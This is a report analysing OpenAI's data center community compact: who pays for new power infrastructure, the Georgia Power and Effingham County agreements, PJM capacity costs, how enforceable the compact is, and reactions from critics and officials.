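OpenAI's earlier promises went further. Its January plan ruled out any increase in local electricity prices, and in July OpenAI told Effingham County, Georgia, that residents' rates would not go up because of the project. Read literally, both promises cover increases caused by scarcity, since they concern the neighbors' bills. But they are much harder for a regulator to check than whether OpenAI paid an invoice, because nobody can observe what a household's bill would have been without the data center.

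### What counts as the full cost?

Even for equipment, "full cost" can mean quite different amounts. Three Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren, Chris Van Hollen and Richard Blumenthal, spent about a year asking technology companies what they count as the full cost. In their October 2026 report, the senators argued that major companies were misleading the public about the costs and benefits of data centers, according to Popli (2026), in *Senate Investigation Challenges Big Tech's Case for AI Data Centers*.

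The senators' offices questioned Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, CoreWeave, Digital Realty and Equinix, but not OpenAI. InternetUA's *Сенат США поставив під сумнів вигоди дата-центрів для ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the TIME article, reports that none of the seven companies accepted that it should pay for all new energy infrastructure needed only because of its data center. The companies said they would cover the direct costs of serving their sites, but that new power plants and transmission lines could also serve other customers.

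The difference is small for a substation that serves only the data center, but large for a new power plant that feeds the whole grid. By the companies' reasoning, other customers should help pay for the plant because they also use it. By the senators' reasoning, the data center should pay for all of it because the utility would not otherwise have built it.

A household gets some use from a new plant, especially when the data center is running below full load. But the household didn't need the plant and had no say in buying it. A utility could settle the dispute by having the data center pay the full cost at first and refunding part of it as other customers come to need the capacity.

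OpenAI's promise to pay for infrastructure "needed to serve" its sites fits either standard. Its January plan was clearer, and offered "funding the incremental generation and grid upgrades our load requires" as one approach, which is close to what the senators wanted. A town that negotiates a local compact could ask for that wording. The question may also come up in Congress. *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the Senate voted 73–25 on November 9 to advance an energy bill with a similar clause on data centers' costs.

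In January, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published the companies' first replies, along with the senators' complaint that paying an electricity bill is not the same as covering the full cost. In its reply, Google said that it, not local residents, pays for "any new grid infrastructure required for our growth." Amazon has said that its electricity costs are not added to residents' bills, and that in some regions it pays more than the cost of powering its data centers, Bisnow reported. Microsoft promised in January to ask for rates that fully cover new generation, transmission and grid upgrades for its AI data centers, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Joins Microsoft in Pledging Data Centers Will Not Shift Energy Costs*.

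Google's and Microsoft's statements are hard to reconcile with the October finding. The most likely explanation seems to be that the companies count less equipment as "required" than the senators do, which is a reason to distrust any promise of this kind that doesn't list the equipment.

The headline of Warren's press release on the report, reprinted by Targeted News Service, said the companies "Are Not Paying Their Full Costs." That goes further than the finding about principles, because a company can refuse to accept a general rule and still pay its full costs at a particular site. The senators published the report less than a month before an election in which their party was campaigning on the issue.

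In Louisiana, for example, Meta is building a $50 billion data center in Richland Parish that is expected to draw 4,500 MW, about four times the peak demand of New Orleans. The local utility, Entergy, wants to buy a power plant in the parish. According to InternetUA, analysts tie the purchase mainly to Meta's project and estimate that it could add $8 to $13 a month to the average customer's bill. Meta denied that its data center is responsible for the cost.

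An Entergy executive acknowledged under oath in October that the Meta deal doesn't guarantee customers any savings and could leave them with part of the burden (Harress, 2026, *Louisiana testimony raises doubts about Entergy promises of Mississippi data center savings*). Entergy had told customers in neighboring Mississippi that data centers would help keep their rates down.

Hawkins (2026) reports in *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval* that one of the gas plants Entergy is building for Meta has also gone over its original budget, and that the utility is preparing to ask for seven more. A company that promises to pay the "full cost" of a plant should therefore specify that it means the final cost, because if it agrees to pay only the estimate, someone else has to pay the difference.

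### Large-load tariffs and collateral

Utilities designed their ordinary rates for customers who come and go in small numbers. Losing a 1,000 MW data center might affect other customers' bills in a way that losing one supermarket does not. Many utilities have therefore proposed large-load tariffs, which are special terms for very big customers and need the state commission's approval.

The main protection is usually a minimum payment. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a data center reserves 1,000 MW under a tariff with an 80% minimum and then uses only 300 MW. It still pays for lines and plants as if it were using 800 MW. The tariff can also require the customer to stay for a set number of years or pay a fee to leave early. These terms discourage developers from reserving far more power than they expect to need, which improves the utility's forecasts.

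Utilities also ask for collateral, because a minimum payment is only useful if the customer can pay it. The collateral can be cash or a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if the customer doesn't. A guarantee from the company itself is weaker, since the utility is most likely to need it when the company has run out of money. OpenAI's "financial assurances" could take any of these forms.

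The special rate that OpenAI's partners accepted for Port Washington, Wisconsin, follows the same idea. A good tariff can deal with most shared and stranded costs, and it applies to every large customer, including those that have made no promises. But a minimum payment doesn't reduce scarcity, and could make it slightly worse, because a customer that has to pay for power anyway has less reason to cut its use.

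### The agreement with Georgia Power

OpenAI's 3,200 MW contract for the Effingham County site is the most detailed public example of its terms. The contract allows a cut of up to 1,000 MW, a form of curtailment that Georgia Power (2026) calls "flexible demand response". The utility can use it when demand on the grid peaks, WSB-TV reported.

A utility needs enough plants to meet demand in its few busiest hours of the year, and some of those plants sit idle the rest of the time. If Georgia Power can count on cutting 1,000 MW in those hours, it needs plants for only 2,200 MW of OpenAI's demand. It can then build fewer plants and buy less power when prices are highest. Curtailment therefore reduces scarcity, which the other payments don't. Georgia Power describes the curtailment commitment as among the largest in the country for a single facility.

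The cut's value to other customers depends on details such as how many hours a year Georgia Power can use it and how much notice the utility must give. If Georgia Power builds enough plants for the full 3,200 MW anyway, the cut could still prevent a blackout, but it would save customers much less money.

Staff at the Georgia Public Service Commission approved the contract on August 26, after negotiating additional protections. The Current GA's *PSC boosts safeguards in Georgia Power's massive contract with OpenAI* (2026) describes the main ones:

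- If a large customer ends its contract early, Georgia Power will not try to recover the lost revenue from households and small businesses.
- The utility will put at least $15 a month of "downward pressure" on the typical household's bill from 2029 through 2031.
- It will publish a summary of the contract, which is otherwise secret, and report twice a year on its large data center customers.

The promise on lost revenue is stronger than collateral because it isn't limited to a fixed sum. If OpenAI leaves, the loss should fall on Georgia Power's shareholders or on other large customers. But Georgia Power describes the promise as applying when customers terminate a contract, so it seems to leave out demand that the utility planned for but that never led to a contract.

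That gap could be expensive. In December 2025 the commission approved an expansion of Georgia Power's generating capacity by about 10,000 MW, largely to serve data centers. Fortune (2025) reported that construction will cost $16.3 billion, but that commission staff expected customers to pay $50 billion to $60 billion over the coming decades, including interest and the utility's profit. Opponents said the expansion was a bet with existing customers' money on demand that might not appear.

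Georgia Power says large customers will share the fixed costs. In an agreement that month, it promised to base its 2028 rate request on at least $556 million a year in revenue from them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Georgia Power puts new agreement on the table for data center loads* (2025). It estimated that the typical household would pay at least $8.50 a month less than it otherwise would. The August agreement raised the figure to $15 a month, or $180 a year.

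That is a meaningful amount, but it doesn't guarantee lower bills. The Current GA noted that storm repairs and fuel costs could push bills up by more than $15. The saving is also measured against a bill that nobody will ever receive, so households can't check that they got it. The promise lasts three years and ends before OpenAI's site is due to reach full power in 2032, while customers will be paying for the new plants for decades. Large customers may well keep lowering other people's bills after the promise ends, but Georgia Power hasn't promised this.

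Environmental groups were divided about how much to trust the agreement. Georgia Conservation Voters thought it might be the best data center regulation in the country, if the commission enforces it when it next sets rates in 2028. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) had opposed the contract earlier in August. NRDC (2026) cited an expert witness, John Wilson, who testified that Georgia's rules would protect customers only "if diligently implemented by Georgia Power", and that they left the utility a lot of discretion.

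Wilson raised this concern before the August protections, which remove some of that discretion. But outsiders still can't read the contract, so they have little way to verify the size of OpenAI's collateral or the curtailment terms.

### What scarcity has cost in the PJM region

PJM Interconnection runs the grid and the wholesale power market for Washington, D.C., and all or part of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois. Its territory includes OpenAI's planned site in Pike County, Ohio, but not Effingham County, Georgia. Georgia Power mostly builds its own plants or signs contracts for power, so the figures below don't apply to Georgia.

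PJM holds capacity auctions, in which power plant owners offer to have their plants available during a future year that runs from June to May. The total cost of this capacity rose from $2.2 billion for 2024–25 to $14.7 billion for 2025–26, according to TechRepublic's *Elizabeth Warren, Other Senators Probe Whether AI Data Centers Are Driving Up*.

The market's independent monitor, Monitoring Analytics, ran alternative versions of the auction and compared them with the actual results. It attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion to data centers, RTO Insider reported. The monitor has since made an estimate for each auction. The table's 2026–27 figures are the three-year totals in Bloomberg's *Data Centers Added $6.5 Billion to Big US Grid's Power Cost* (2026) minus the figures for the other two years. The latest year's figures come from Utility Dive, a trade publication.

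| Year of supply | Total capacity cost | Attributed to data centers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 63% |
| 2026–27 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027–28 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028–29 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |
| All four | $63.6 billion | $29.4 billion | 46% |

The falling share doesn't necessarily mean that data centers are becoming less of a problem. In the latest auction, held in July 2026, the price reached a federally approved cap of $325 per MW-day, according to BTW Media. Once the price is at the cap, more demand adds to a shortage of capacity instead of raising the price. Even with capacity that PJM had secured outside the auction, the region was 6,831 MW short of what it needed for reliability. The computing equipment planned for Pike County could draw about 8,000 MW, more than the shortfall, though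 new power plants for the site would offset some or all of that.

Most of the cost so far comes from data centers that didn't exist when PJM held the auctions. For 2027–28, about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion was for unbuilt ones that might open in time, Utility Dive reported. Forecasts of their demand raised capacity prices by 61%, while existing and committed data centers raised them by 4%, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026).

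This makes speculative projects costly even if nobody builds them. Developers often ask several utilities for power when they intend to build only one project, and a forecast that counts some of those requests twice raises the price for everyone. OpenAI's financial assurance could help a little, because a developer that has to pledge money is less likely to reserve power it won't use. But the assurance comes before "major spending" begins, and by then the utility may already have included the project in its forecast.

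Households do not bear all of the $29.4 billion, because data centers buy capacity too and pay part of the increase themselves. PJM also cautioned that the auction totals are not customers' final costs, because some utilities own plants or have separate contracts. The effect on a household's bill varies by state and utility (Southern Maryland News Net, *Data Center Power Demand Expected to Add Billions in Costs Across Maryland*, 2026).

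The monitor estimated what data centers added to the price by recalculating the auction without them and leaving everything else the same. But old plants had also closed, and new ones were slow to connect. Fixing either problem would also have lowered the price, so the shares assigned to each cause might add up to more than 100%. The estimates are good evidence that capacity would have been much cheaper without data centers, but weaker evidence that data centers alone were to blame.

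Data centers accounted for 9% of the wholesale price of power in PJM in the first half of 2026, or $10.48 per megawatt-hour, according to the monitor's report (Utility Dive, 2026). A household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours (one megawatt-hour) a month would pay roughly $10.50 a month, or $126 a year, if its utility passed on the whole amount. That is more than twice the invented $55. The true figure may be lower where a utility owns its plants. It could also be higher, because the estimate leaves out any effect of data centers on transmission costs and on the price of the electricity itself.

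PJM's high prices may not come down soon. The grid operator expects its summer peak to grow from 156 GW in 2026 to 183 GW by 2030, largely because of data centers. High prices would normally attract new power plants and then fall, but *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), written for New Jersey's utility regulator, concluded that obstacles outside the market are keeping developers from adding supply fast enough.

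### When a data center lowers rates

The evidence from PJM comes from a region that is short of power. Elsewhere, a new data center may be good for other customers. In November 2026 the Brattle Group, an economics consultancy, estimated that a large new customer can cut other customers' rates by as much as 6% or raise them by as much as 9%, depending on the circumstances. On a bill of $150 a month, that is between $9 less and $13.50 more. Roberts (2026), in *The truth about data centers and electricity prices*, interviewed Long Lam and Natalie Northrup, who co-wrote the analysis.

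Neighbors' bills are most likely to fall where the utility has spare power plants and the data center can use less power when demand peaks. They are more likely to rise where the utility has to build expensive new plants and the contract lets the data center pay only part of their cost. Roberts wrote that regulators control most of what determines whether bills rise or fall, with tools such as minimum bills and a requirement that data centers bring their own power.

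So a town shouldn't assume that a data center will raise its electricity bills, or rely on a company's assurance that it won't. NPR's *AI data centers* (2026) pointed out that even after the fact, it is hard to establish how much of the cost households bear. Their share depends on how a commission divides shared costs among customers, and on contracts that companies often keep secret.

The states and the federal government share authority over power prices, so no single politician or agency can keep every data center cost off consumers' bills, according to *Talk on Data Center Reform is Cheap. Our Electricity Bills Are Not* (Jacobs, 2026), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group. Because the grid crosses state lines, a data center in Ohio can raise bills in New Jersey. The New Jersey customers get nothing from a compact with the Ohio county that hosts the site,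 and they have no vote on the project.

Jacobs thinks utilities and data center companies could do more themselves. PJM's monitor, for example, has proposed requiring new data centers to secure new generation through 15-year contracts. If a data center didn't have such a contract, its electricity supplier would have to buy capacity for it in a separate auction. The companies whose demand causes the scarcity would then pay much of its cost.

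OpenAI could promise the same thing in its compact without waiting for PJM, by committing to bring enough new supply for each site or to cut its use whenever the region runs short. It has already made versions of both promises, with the curtailment in Georgia and with SB Energy's plan to build most of the power supply for the site in Milam County, Texas. New plants take years to build, though, and if OpenAI chose gas, the plants would pollute the air around the site while protecting people's bills across the region.

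## Which sites does the compact cover, and who can enforce it?

The compact applies only to future data centers that OpenAI both owns and operates. None of the sites announced so far clearly meets both conditions, because OpenAI rents most of its computing capacity. Typically a developer puts up the buildings, a cloud company such as Oracle runs the servers, and OpenAI pays to use them. OpenAI called this approach "intentionally partner-centric" in April 2026 but said its financing and partnerships might change.

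### OpenAI's known sites

Much of the list dates from September 2025, when OpenAI and its partners announced five sites in addition to the one in Abilene, Texas, as AP's *OpenAI shows off Stargate AI data center in Texas* reported. Three of the five are with Oracle. Together with an expansion, they added more than 5.5 GW, according to Converge Digest's *OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank unveil 5 new Stargate AI data center sites*. The other two are with SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI and the parent of SB Energy, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. The sites in Michigan, Georgia and southern Ohio came later.

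| Site | Who owns or develops it | Who operates it | Size | Does the compact cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene and Shackelford County, Texas; Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Oracle and its partners | Oracle in Abilene, probably also at the others | More than 5.5 GW, including Port Washington | No |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage, with Oracle | Probably Oracle | Part of the 5.5 GW above | No |
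| Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin | Microsoft | Probably Microsoft | Not in OpenAI's plan | No |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital, with Oracle | Probably Oracle | About 1 GW | No |
| Milam County, Texas, and Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and SB Energy | Probably the same companies | 1.5 GW together | Probably not |
| Pike County, Ohio | SB Energy | SB Energy | About 8 GW of computing equipment | No |
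| Effingham County, Georgia | OpenAI, apparently through an affiliate | Undecided in July | 3.2 GW | Probably, if OpenAI runs it |

Operators marked "probably" are inferred from who develops each site. BTW Media's *OpenAI plans 3.2GW Georgia data centre campus* supports these inferences by describing Oracle and SoftBank as holding the hardware at Stargate sites.

Effingham County is the only site with a good claim to be covered. OpenAI is designing and developing it instead of leasing space from another operator, according to W.Media's *OpenAI plans to build its own 3.2 GW data center campus* (2026). But in July OpenAI said it still had to work out financing and the "operating model," among other things. If it hired a contractor to run the site under its control, most people would still say OpenAI operated it. If it sold the buildings to an investor and leased them back, the compact, read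 literally, would no longer apply.

The site's tax break also complicates the question of ownership. Under a contract between Effingham County, its development authority and its school district, a company that receives such a break leases property from the authority and makes agreed payments in place of property tax. The Current GA's *Effingham promises homeowner tax breaks from part of OpenAI windfall* (2026) reported that the authority would need to take back title to the land, though not control of it, to give OpenAI its tax break. OpenAI would then formally be a tenant. It would be unreasonable for OpenAI to use that technicality to escape the compact, and the company hasn't suggested that it would. It could remove the doubt by promising to cover every site it controls.

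### How much of the planned capacity is inside?

The compact probably covers about 15% of OpenAI's data center capacity, and possibly none. OpenAI had secured more than 10 GW by late April. Adding 3.2 GW for Effingham County and 8 GW for Pike County makes at least 21.2 GW, and Effingham's share of that is 15%. Harlow's *OpenAI Plans to Build Data Center Near Ann Arbor* gives an older total of more than 8 GW for the sites announced by October 2025. Using that total instead of the 10 GW makes Effingham's share 17%.

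The estimate is rough. The April total may already have included some of the Georgia capacity, in which case the share would be nearer 18%. The Pike County figure counts only computing equipment, while Effingham's counts all the power the site will draw, so a like-for-like share would be somewhat lower. "Secured" capacity also includes buildings that may never be built. The biggest uncertainty is whether OpenAI will own and operate the Effingham site, because the share falls to zero if it doesn't.

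The share could grow quickly if OpenAI develops its next sites itself. But OpenAI decides how to structure each deal, so it decides whether the compact applies. It is unlikely to give up ownership just to avoid noise studies and yearly reports, because they cost so much less than financing a site. It might well do so for financial reasons, though, and residents would then lose the compact's protection.

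Towns outside the compact still have some promises. OpenAI's January plan covered every Stargate site, and Microsoft's commitments apply in Mount Pleasant. OpenAI announced more commitments at the groundbreaking in Saline in June (*Building the infrastructure for the Intelligence Age in Michigan*, 2026). But residents of these places have to work out which company promised what. In Pike County, for instance, OpenAI said that its landlord, SB Energy, would pay for the grid upgrades and new transmission lines. If the money didn't arrive, OpenAI could say that SB Energy was responsible for paying it.

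### What makes a promise enforceable

A company's public promise is usually not a contract. In a contract, each side gives something, and OpenAI published the compact without asking for anything in return. Courts sometimes enforce a one-sided promise when a person reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. A homeowner who has lived next to the site for 20 years would find that hard to show.

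Breaking its word would still hurt OpenAI, because it wants to build in many more places and opponents there would hear about it. That pressure is strongest while the company is seeking approvals and much weaker once a site is finished, even though the neighbors have to live with the noise and water use for decades.

The table lists the usual ways to turn a promise into an obligation.

| Instrument | Who could act on a breach | What they could do | Does OpenAI use it? |
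|---|---|---|---|
| Community benefits agreement | The residents' groups that signed it | Sue for money or a court order | Not in the compact, though a local compact could take this form |
| Development agreement | The public body that signed it | Sue, or withhold what it offered in return | Yes, in Effingham County, but separately from the compact |
| Permit or zoning condition | The local government, and sometimes neighbors | Fine the owner, stop work or revoke the permit | Not in the compact |
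| Utility contract or tariff | The utility and the state utility commission | Collect minimum payments or use the collateral | Yes, in Georgia; the compact's financial assurance would probably work this way |
| Clawback | The government that gave the tax break | Recover some or all of the money | OpenAI recommends it in the blueprint but doesn't promise it in the compact |
| Court-approved settlement | Either side, through the court | Ask the judge to enforce it | The developer has one with Saline Township |

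A community benefits agreement is the only one of these that residents normally sign themselves. The NAACP template discussed earlier is a contract between a developer and a coalition of local groups, with benefits that are meant to be "measurable" and "enforceable." Signing gives the coalition a right to sue, but enforcing the agreement also takes money for a lawyer and the patience to check the developer's reports every year. Someone also has to decide which groups represent the town. In return for the benefits, developers often want the coalition to support the project, which outright opponents won't do.

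Permit conditions don't depend on a coalition, and they usually apply to whoever owns the land. A noise limit in a permit would still apply after a sale, but a promise by OpenAI might not. A town could take the compact's vaguer clauses, add numerical limits and write them into the permit.

It isn't clear yet which of these forms OpenAI's local compacts will take. The company said its Georgia Community Compact would "memorialize" its commitments and contain clear accountability measures, which could describe either a signed contract or a brochure. Residents can tell which it is by checking who signs besides OpenAI and what happens after a breach.

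An audit alone doesn't give anyone a right to sue. The one in Georgia will cover all of OpenAI's commitments there, according to Axios' *OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia* (2026). It should make a breach easier to prove, which would help anyone who already has that right, but others could only use the findings to support a complaint.

### OpenAI's agreement in Effingham County

OpenAI has already accepted obligations in Effingham County that are more concrete than anything in the compact. Its affiliate Octans GA LLC signed a memorandum of understanding with the county's industrial development authority, a public body that recruits employers. The Current GA's *Anatomy of a secret coastal Georgia data center deal* (2026) reports that the memorandum commits the company to invest $4 billion and create 80 jobs in each of five construction phases from 2028 to 2034.

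That adds up to $20 billion and 400 jobs. The investment matches the county's valuation of the project, though the $30 billion estimate is 50% higher. OpenAI had told residents to expect thousands of jobs, but that forecast combined construction work with permanent on-site jobs. Its commitment to the authority is for 400, or 125 per gigawatt, well under half the rate it forecasts for Pike County. OpenAI may create many more than 400, since companies normally agree only to what they are sure of delivering, but the number in the contract is the one a town can count on.

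In return, the authority granted a 50% property tax abatement for 15 years. OpenAI's tax rate stays at the 2026 level throughout, so the company won't benefit from later county rate cuts, according to the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI plans $20B data center in Effingham County*. For example, if the full tax on the site were $100 million a year at the 2026 rate, OpenAI would pay $50 million. If the county then cut its rate by 20%, OpenAI would still pay $50 million, while an owner without an abatement would pay $80 million for the same property.

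The authority says the county and schools will receive more revenue with the abatement than without it. In the example, that could be true only if the county would otherwise cut its tax rate by more than half, or if a larger tax base would reduce other revenue, such as state aid for schools. Either is possible in a small county with a $20 billion project. The claim is still a forecast, and the authority is defending its own decision.

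The authority can enforce the compact because it is a party to the agreement. How useful that is depends on the penalty for missing a target and on whether OpenAI itself guarantees its affiliate's obligations, since a judgment against a company with few assets may be impossible to collect. Residents are not parties, and those who object to the project have instead sued under open-meetings and public-records laws. In October they asked a judge to void the land deal without a trial, according to Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Data Center Plaintiffs Ask Judge to Void Land Deal*. Their suit concerns how the authority made the deal, so winning might undo it but wouldn't give them a right to enforce OpenAI's promises about noise, water or school meals.

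The timing also weakened residents' bargaining position. The site was already zoned for industry, so OpenAI needed no rezoning that opponents could challenge. The tax break was one of the few things the county could still trade for stronger terms, and the authority approved it the evening before the public announcement. The authority's chief executive, Brandt Herndon, said its development agreement for the industrial park hadn't required the incentive, according to the Effingham Herald's *How OpenAI's Effingham data center moved forward without public input*. The authority could have announced the project first and asked residents what they wanted in exchange for the tax break.

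SB Energy, OpenAI's landlord in Pike County, has more leverage than the county and reportedly didn't rely on a voluntary promise that OpenAI would stay for 20 years. According to SiliconANGLE, the chipmaker Nvidia has agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI drops its lease and no other tenant appears, up to $105 billion if SB Energy has to sell the site. It is therefore reasonable for a county to want its own terms in writing too.

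### What the blueprint asks governments to do

OpenAI's policy blueprint could matter to more people than the compact, because a law applies to a site whoever owns it. OpenAI argued that companies' voluntary commitments need the support of federal, state and local rules. Its main proposals, as EconoTimes and Deutscher describe them, fall into three groups:

- **Electricity costs and connections.** Large customers would pay the costs they cause and pledge money in advance, in case their projects shrink or fail. Sites that can safely cut their use when power is scarce would get easier connections to the grid.
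- **Power supply.** Congress would speed up transmission upgrades, and restore and expand tax incentives for clean electricity.
- **Openness.** Developers would report on water, energy, noise and hiring, and could use NDAs only for narrow purposes. Governments would publish the terms of tax deals, attach measurable commitments and recover the money when developers fall short.

OpenAI also wants developers to share their purchasing plans early so that local suppliers can compete for the work.

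Under the connection proposal, a data center would agree to use less power when demand on the grid is highest. Utilities often make a new customer wait until the grid can serve it in the busiest hour of the year. In a made-up example, a line can carry 1,000 MW, and other customers use 900 MW at the peak but no more than 600 MW the rest of the time. A 400 MW data center that always draws full power has to wait for a bigger line. One that drops to 100 MW at the peak can connect right away. The data center opens sooner and other customers avoid some of the cost of new equipment, as long as the utility can enforce the cut.

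### A request to be bound, or for milder rules?

On a favorable reading, OpenAI wants the law to hold it and its competitors to the same terms. The rules on costs are good evidence for this. They would cover the sites OpenAI rents, which make up most of its planned capacity and are left out of the compact. Neither OpenAI nor its landlords could then drop a promise when it became expensive. The proposals on tax deals would also apply to arrangements like the one in Effingham County, where the public learned of the tax break only after the authority had approved it.

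OpenAI was also interested in such rules before the election. The policy agenda it published in June included a section on infrastructure and energy (OpenAI, 2026). In August it accepted Governor Abbott's standards for data centers in Texas, but that is weaker evidence because OpenAI said it was already meeting most of them.

The less favorable reading is that OpenAI is offering mild rules to head off strict ones. The proposed faster connections and new transmission lines would let it open sites sooner, and the proposed tax incentives would make power for those sites cheaper, partly at taxpayers' expense. OpenAI has already promised to accept many of the burdens at its own sites, so a law would mainly add costs for competitors that haven't. This is a reason for lawmakers to treat the blueprint as a minimum, but not to reject the rules, since a town benefits from an enforceable noise report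 whatever the motive of the company that proposed it.

The proposals that EconoTimes and Deutscher list also include no way for residents to vote on a project, limit its size or keep it a set distance from homes. Voters on November 3 mostly chose bans, and Senator Warnock called for a moratorium in Georgia while visiting a future OpenAI site, according to his office's *Warnock Visits Future OpenAI Data Center Site, Calls for Statewide Moratorium*. An OpenAI spokesperson offered communities only "a say in how [data centers are] built," according to Sataua.

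OpenAI's proposals don't mention bans, but that proves little, because a company can hardly be expected to propose a law against its own business. In these proposals, OpenAI also doesn't ask states or Congress to override local bans or take away anyone's vote. If a town kept its power to refuse data centers and gained the blueprint's rules, it would be better off than it is now.

The evidence from lobbying is more troubling but less direct. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that OpenAI's top strategist calls the company's route through the state legislatures "reverse federalism," and that its president helps fund a super PAC (a political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that wants federal law to override state AI laws. That fight is about AI regulation in general, not where data centers go, and the president's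 donations aren't the company's own. Still, the lobbying shows that people at the top of OpenAI are willing to move a decision to another level of government when they expect better rules there. Lehane's memo against a data center moratorium, which he wrote the same week, is clearer evidence of what the company opposes.

The evidence suggests that OpenAI sincerely wants rules on how data centers get built and who pays for them, but would resist rules letting the public refuse them. How it responds to actual bills will be better evidence than the blueprint. A state could combine strict cost rules and clawbacks with a guarantee of local votes. If OpenAI supported the whole bill, the favorable reading would look much stronger. If it backed the cost rules only in exchange for an end to local bans, the blueprint would look more like an opening offer.

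## How did critics, officials and host communities receive it?

Few people outside the press seem to have responded to the compact directly, and much of the early comment was about OpenAI's new name for data centers. Two of OpenAI's largest projects, in Effingham County, Georgia, and Pike County, Ohio, were going through local approvals in November. Residents argued about the projects all month, but no resident, council or school board in either county appears to have taken a public position on the compact.

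### The name "compute campus"

OpenAI was already using the word "campus" in January, when it called the site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, "our latest AI campus." By November it argued that "compute campus" was the better description. A spokesperson told Business Insider that the term fits the scale and role of these sites, which are "long-term investments in computing, energy infrastructure and skilled work," according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's plan to make data centers less hated* (2026). In its policy blueprint, OpenAI also ties the name to the steady work it expects hardware upgrades to bring to skilled workers and local suppliers, Sataua reported.

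OpenAI seems to have expected an argument. VandeHei and Allen described the new name as intentionally provocative, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane told them the conversation about data centers was "good and healthy."

Allen Adamson, a veteran brand strategist, told Sataua that "you can't rename your way out of a problem." He compared the change to Facebook renaming itself Meta, which he saw as partly an attempt to escape public anger at its industry, though the company still ran the same social media business. He thought a new name works best after the product has improved, because people then have a reason to look again. He also thought "campus" promised too much, because it suggests a university, or at least a place where researchers work on AI, while the buildings are full of servers and power equipment.

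Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and wants his party to support AI safeguards, thought the term might confuse residents at first. He expected their opinion to be the same as before once they understood what was being built, because they would still see "a big ugly thing in my neighborhood" that used water and raised their bills.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Sataua that the company wants the sites "to support lasting local jobs and economic development beyond our facilities."

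Adamson's rule is more favorable to OpenAI than his one-line verdict, because the company published the name together with promises to change how it builds. Those promises have not yet produced an improved product. The Effingham County site, probably the first that the compact will cover, won't start receiving power until 2028, so residents will hear the new name for more than a year before they can check whether the data center itself is any different.

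A pollster could easily test Steinhauser's prediction by asking half of a sample about a nearby "data center" and the other half about a "compute campus," much as TrueDot split its sample over candidates' positions. The new name might well raise support by a few points among people who have never faced a project, but it would probably have less effect in a town where the developer has already applied for a permit.

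TechSpot was skeptical for a different reason: more substantial offers than a name have failed. A developer in Pennsylvania promised a $10,000 "grant" and still didn't win people over. TechSpot published its article on November 2, three days before anyone could read the compact, so it was responding to the name and the publicity plan.

### National groups and politicians

Some of the sharpest commentary was about a CNBC interview that OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gave the day after the compact came out. Friar said that if the midterms meant more attention to data centers and communities, OpenAI would keep working "to build trust with them." She also said the company would build these relationships "so we can get the compute we need." Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Hears Voters' Overwhelming Rebuke To Data Centers, Vows to Build More*, an article for the technology site Futurism,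 takes this as evidence that OpenAI sees the backlash as more or less a messaging problem.

That reading is a little harsh. Nobody supposed that OpenAI had any other reason to court small towns, and a company that needs approvals has some incentive to offer good terms. Landymore's underlying complaint is harder to answer. Most of the voters on November 3 had refused data centers, and Friar responded by promising a better approach to the next town. She also said that anyone who doubts the demand for AI is making "a losing argument," but few of the objections in the polls were about demand.

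In Gladstone (2026), *Elections Across U.S. Are Clear Rebuke of Unchecked AI Data Center Buildout*, the environmental group Food & Water Watch, which campaigns against data centers, called the election a rebuke to their "unchecked" growth. The next day, the same day as the compact, it announced that more than 160 groups had asked Congress to reject "permitting reform" and keep AI data centers off public lands. In that statement, Gladstone (2026), *160+ Groups to Congress*, it accused technology companies of looking to public lands "as a way around growing opposition."

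Neither statement was a reply to OpenAI, but the second conflicts with what the company wants. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks Congress to speed up transmission upgrades, and faster approval of power lines is a large part of what most people in Washington mean by permitting reform. The Pike County project would also be partly on land that the US Department of Energy controls. The groups may have been thinking of forests and rangeland rather than an old uranium plant, so it isn't clear that they would object to that site on the same grounds. Still, OpenAI could keep every promise in the compact without giving these groups either thing they asked Congress for.

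In Georgia, the environmental groups that had commented by August were judging OpenAI's electricity contract, and they disagreed about how far to trust it.

The Democratic senators who questioned what companies mean by "full cost" published their findings in October, before the compact existed, so the findings do not assess it. Senator Raphael Warnock has called for a statewide moratorium in Georgia, which goes well beyond anything OpenAI has offered.

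OpenAI's clearest answer to calls for a moratorium is still the memo in which Lehane compared supporting one to voting for the Iraq war. In the polling he cited, some of it his own, 66% of people supported continued AI development, including 53% who wanted stronger safeguards, and 24% favored a pause, Stanciuc reported. But these figures measure support for developing AI, while a moratorium on data centers concerns where and when to build them. In CNBC's October poll, most of Donald Trump's supporters wanted AI development to continue, but fewer than a third would support a data center near their home.

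**Governors and the White House.** Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, promised voters a moratorium on new data centers, according to Landymore. OpenAI had prepared to work with a different governor, Greg Abbott, whose standards it accepted in August. The compact applies only to OpenAI's future sites, which a moratorium would block, so better terms seem unlikely to satisfy Hinojosa unless she softens her promise in office.

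President Trump's position is closer to OpenAI's. TechSpot reported that Trump, a longtime supporter of data centers, had recently said the companies behind them should make financial deals with local communities to win residents over. His remarks also predate the compact.

Reactions from building trades unions, business groups and the state offices that represent utility customers are harder to find. The unions have reason to like the compact, since OpenAI promises to work with them on training. The state offices would presumably want to know the size of the financial assurance before commenting, and OpenAI hasn't given a figure.

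### Effingham County, Georgia

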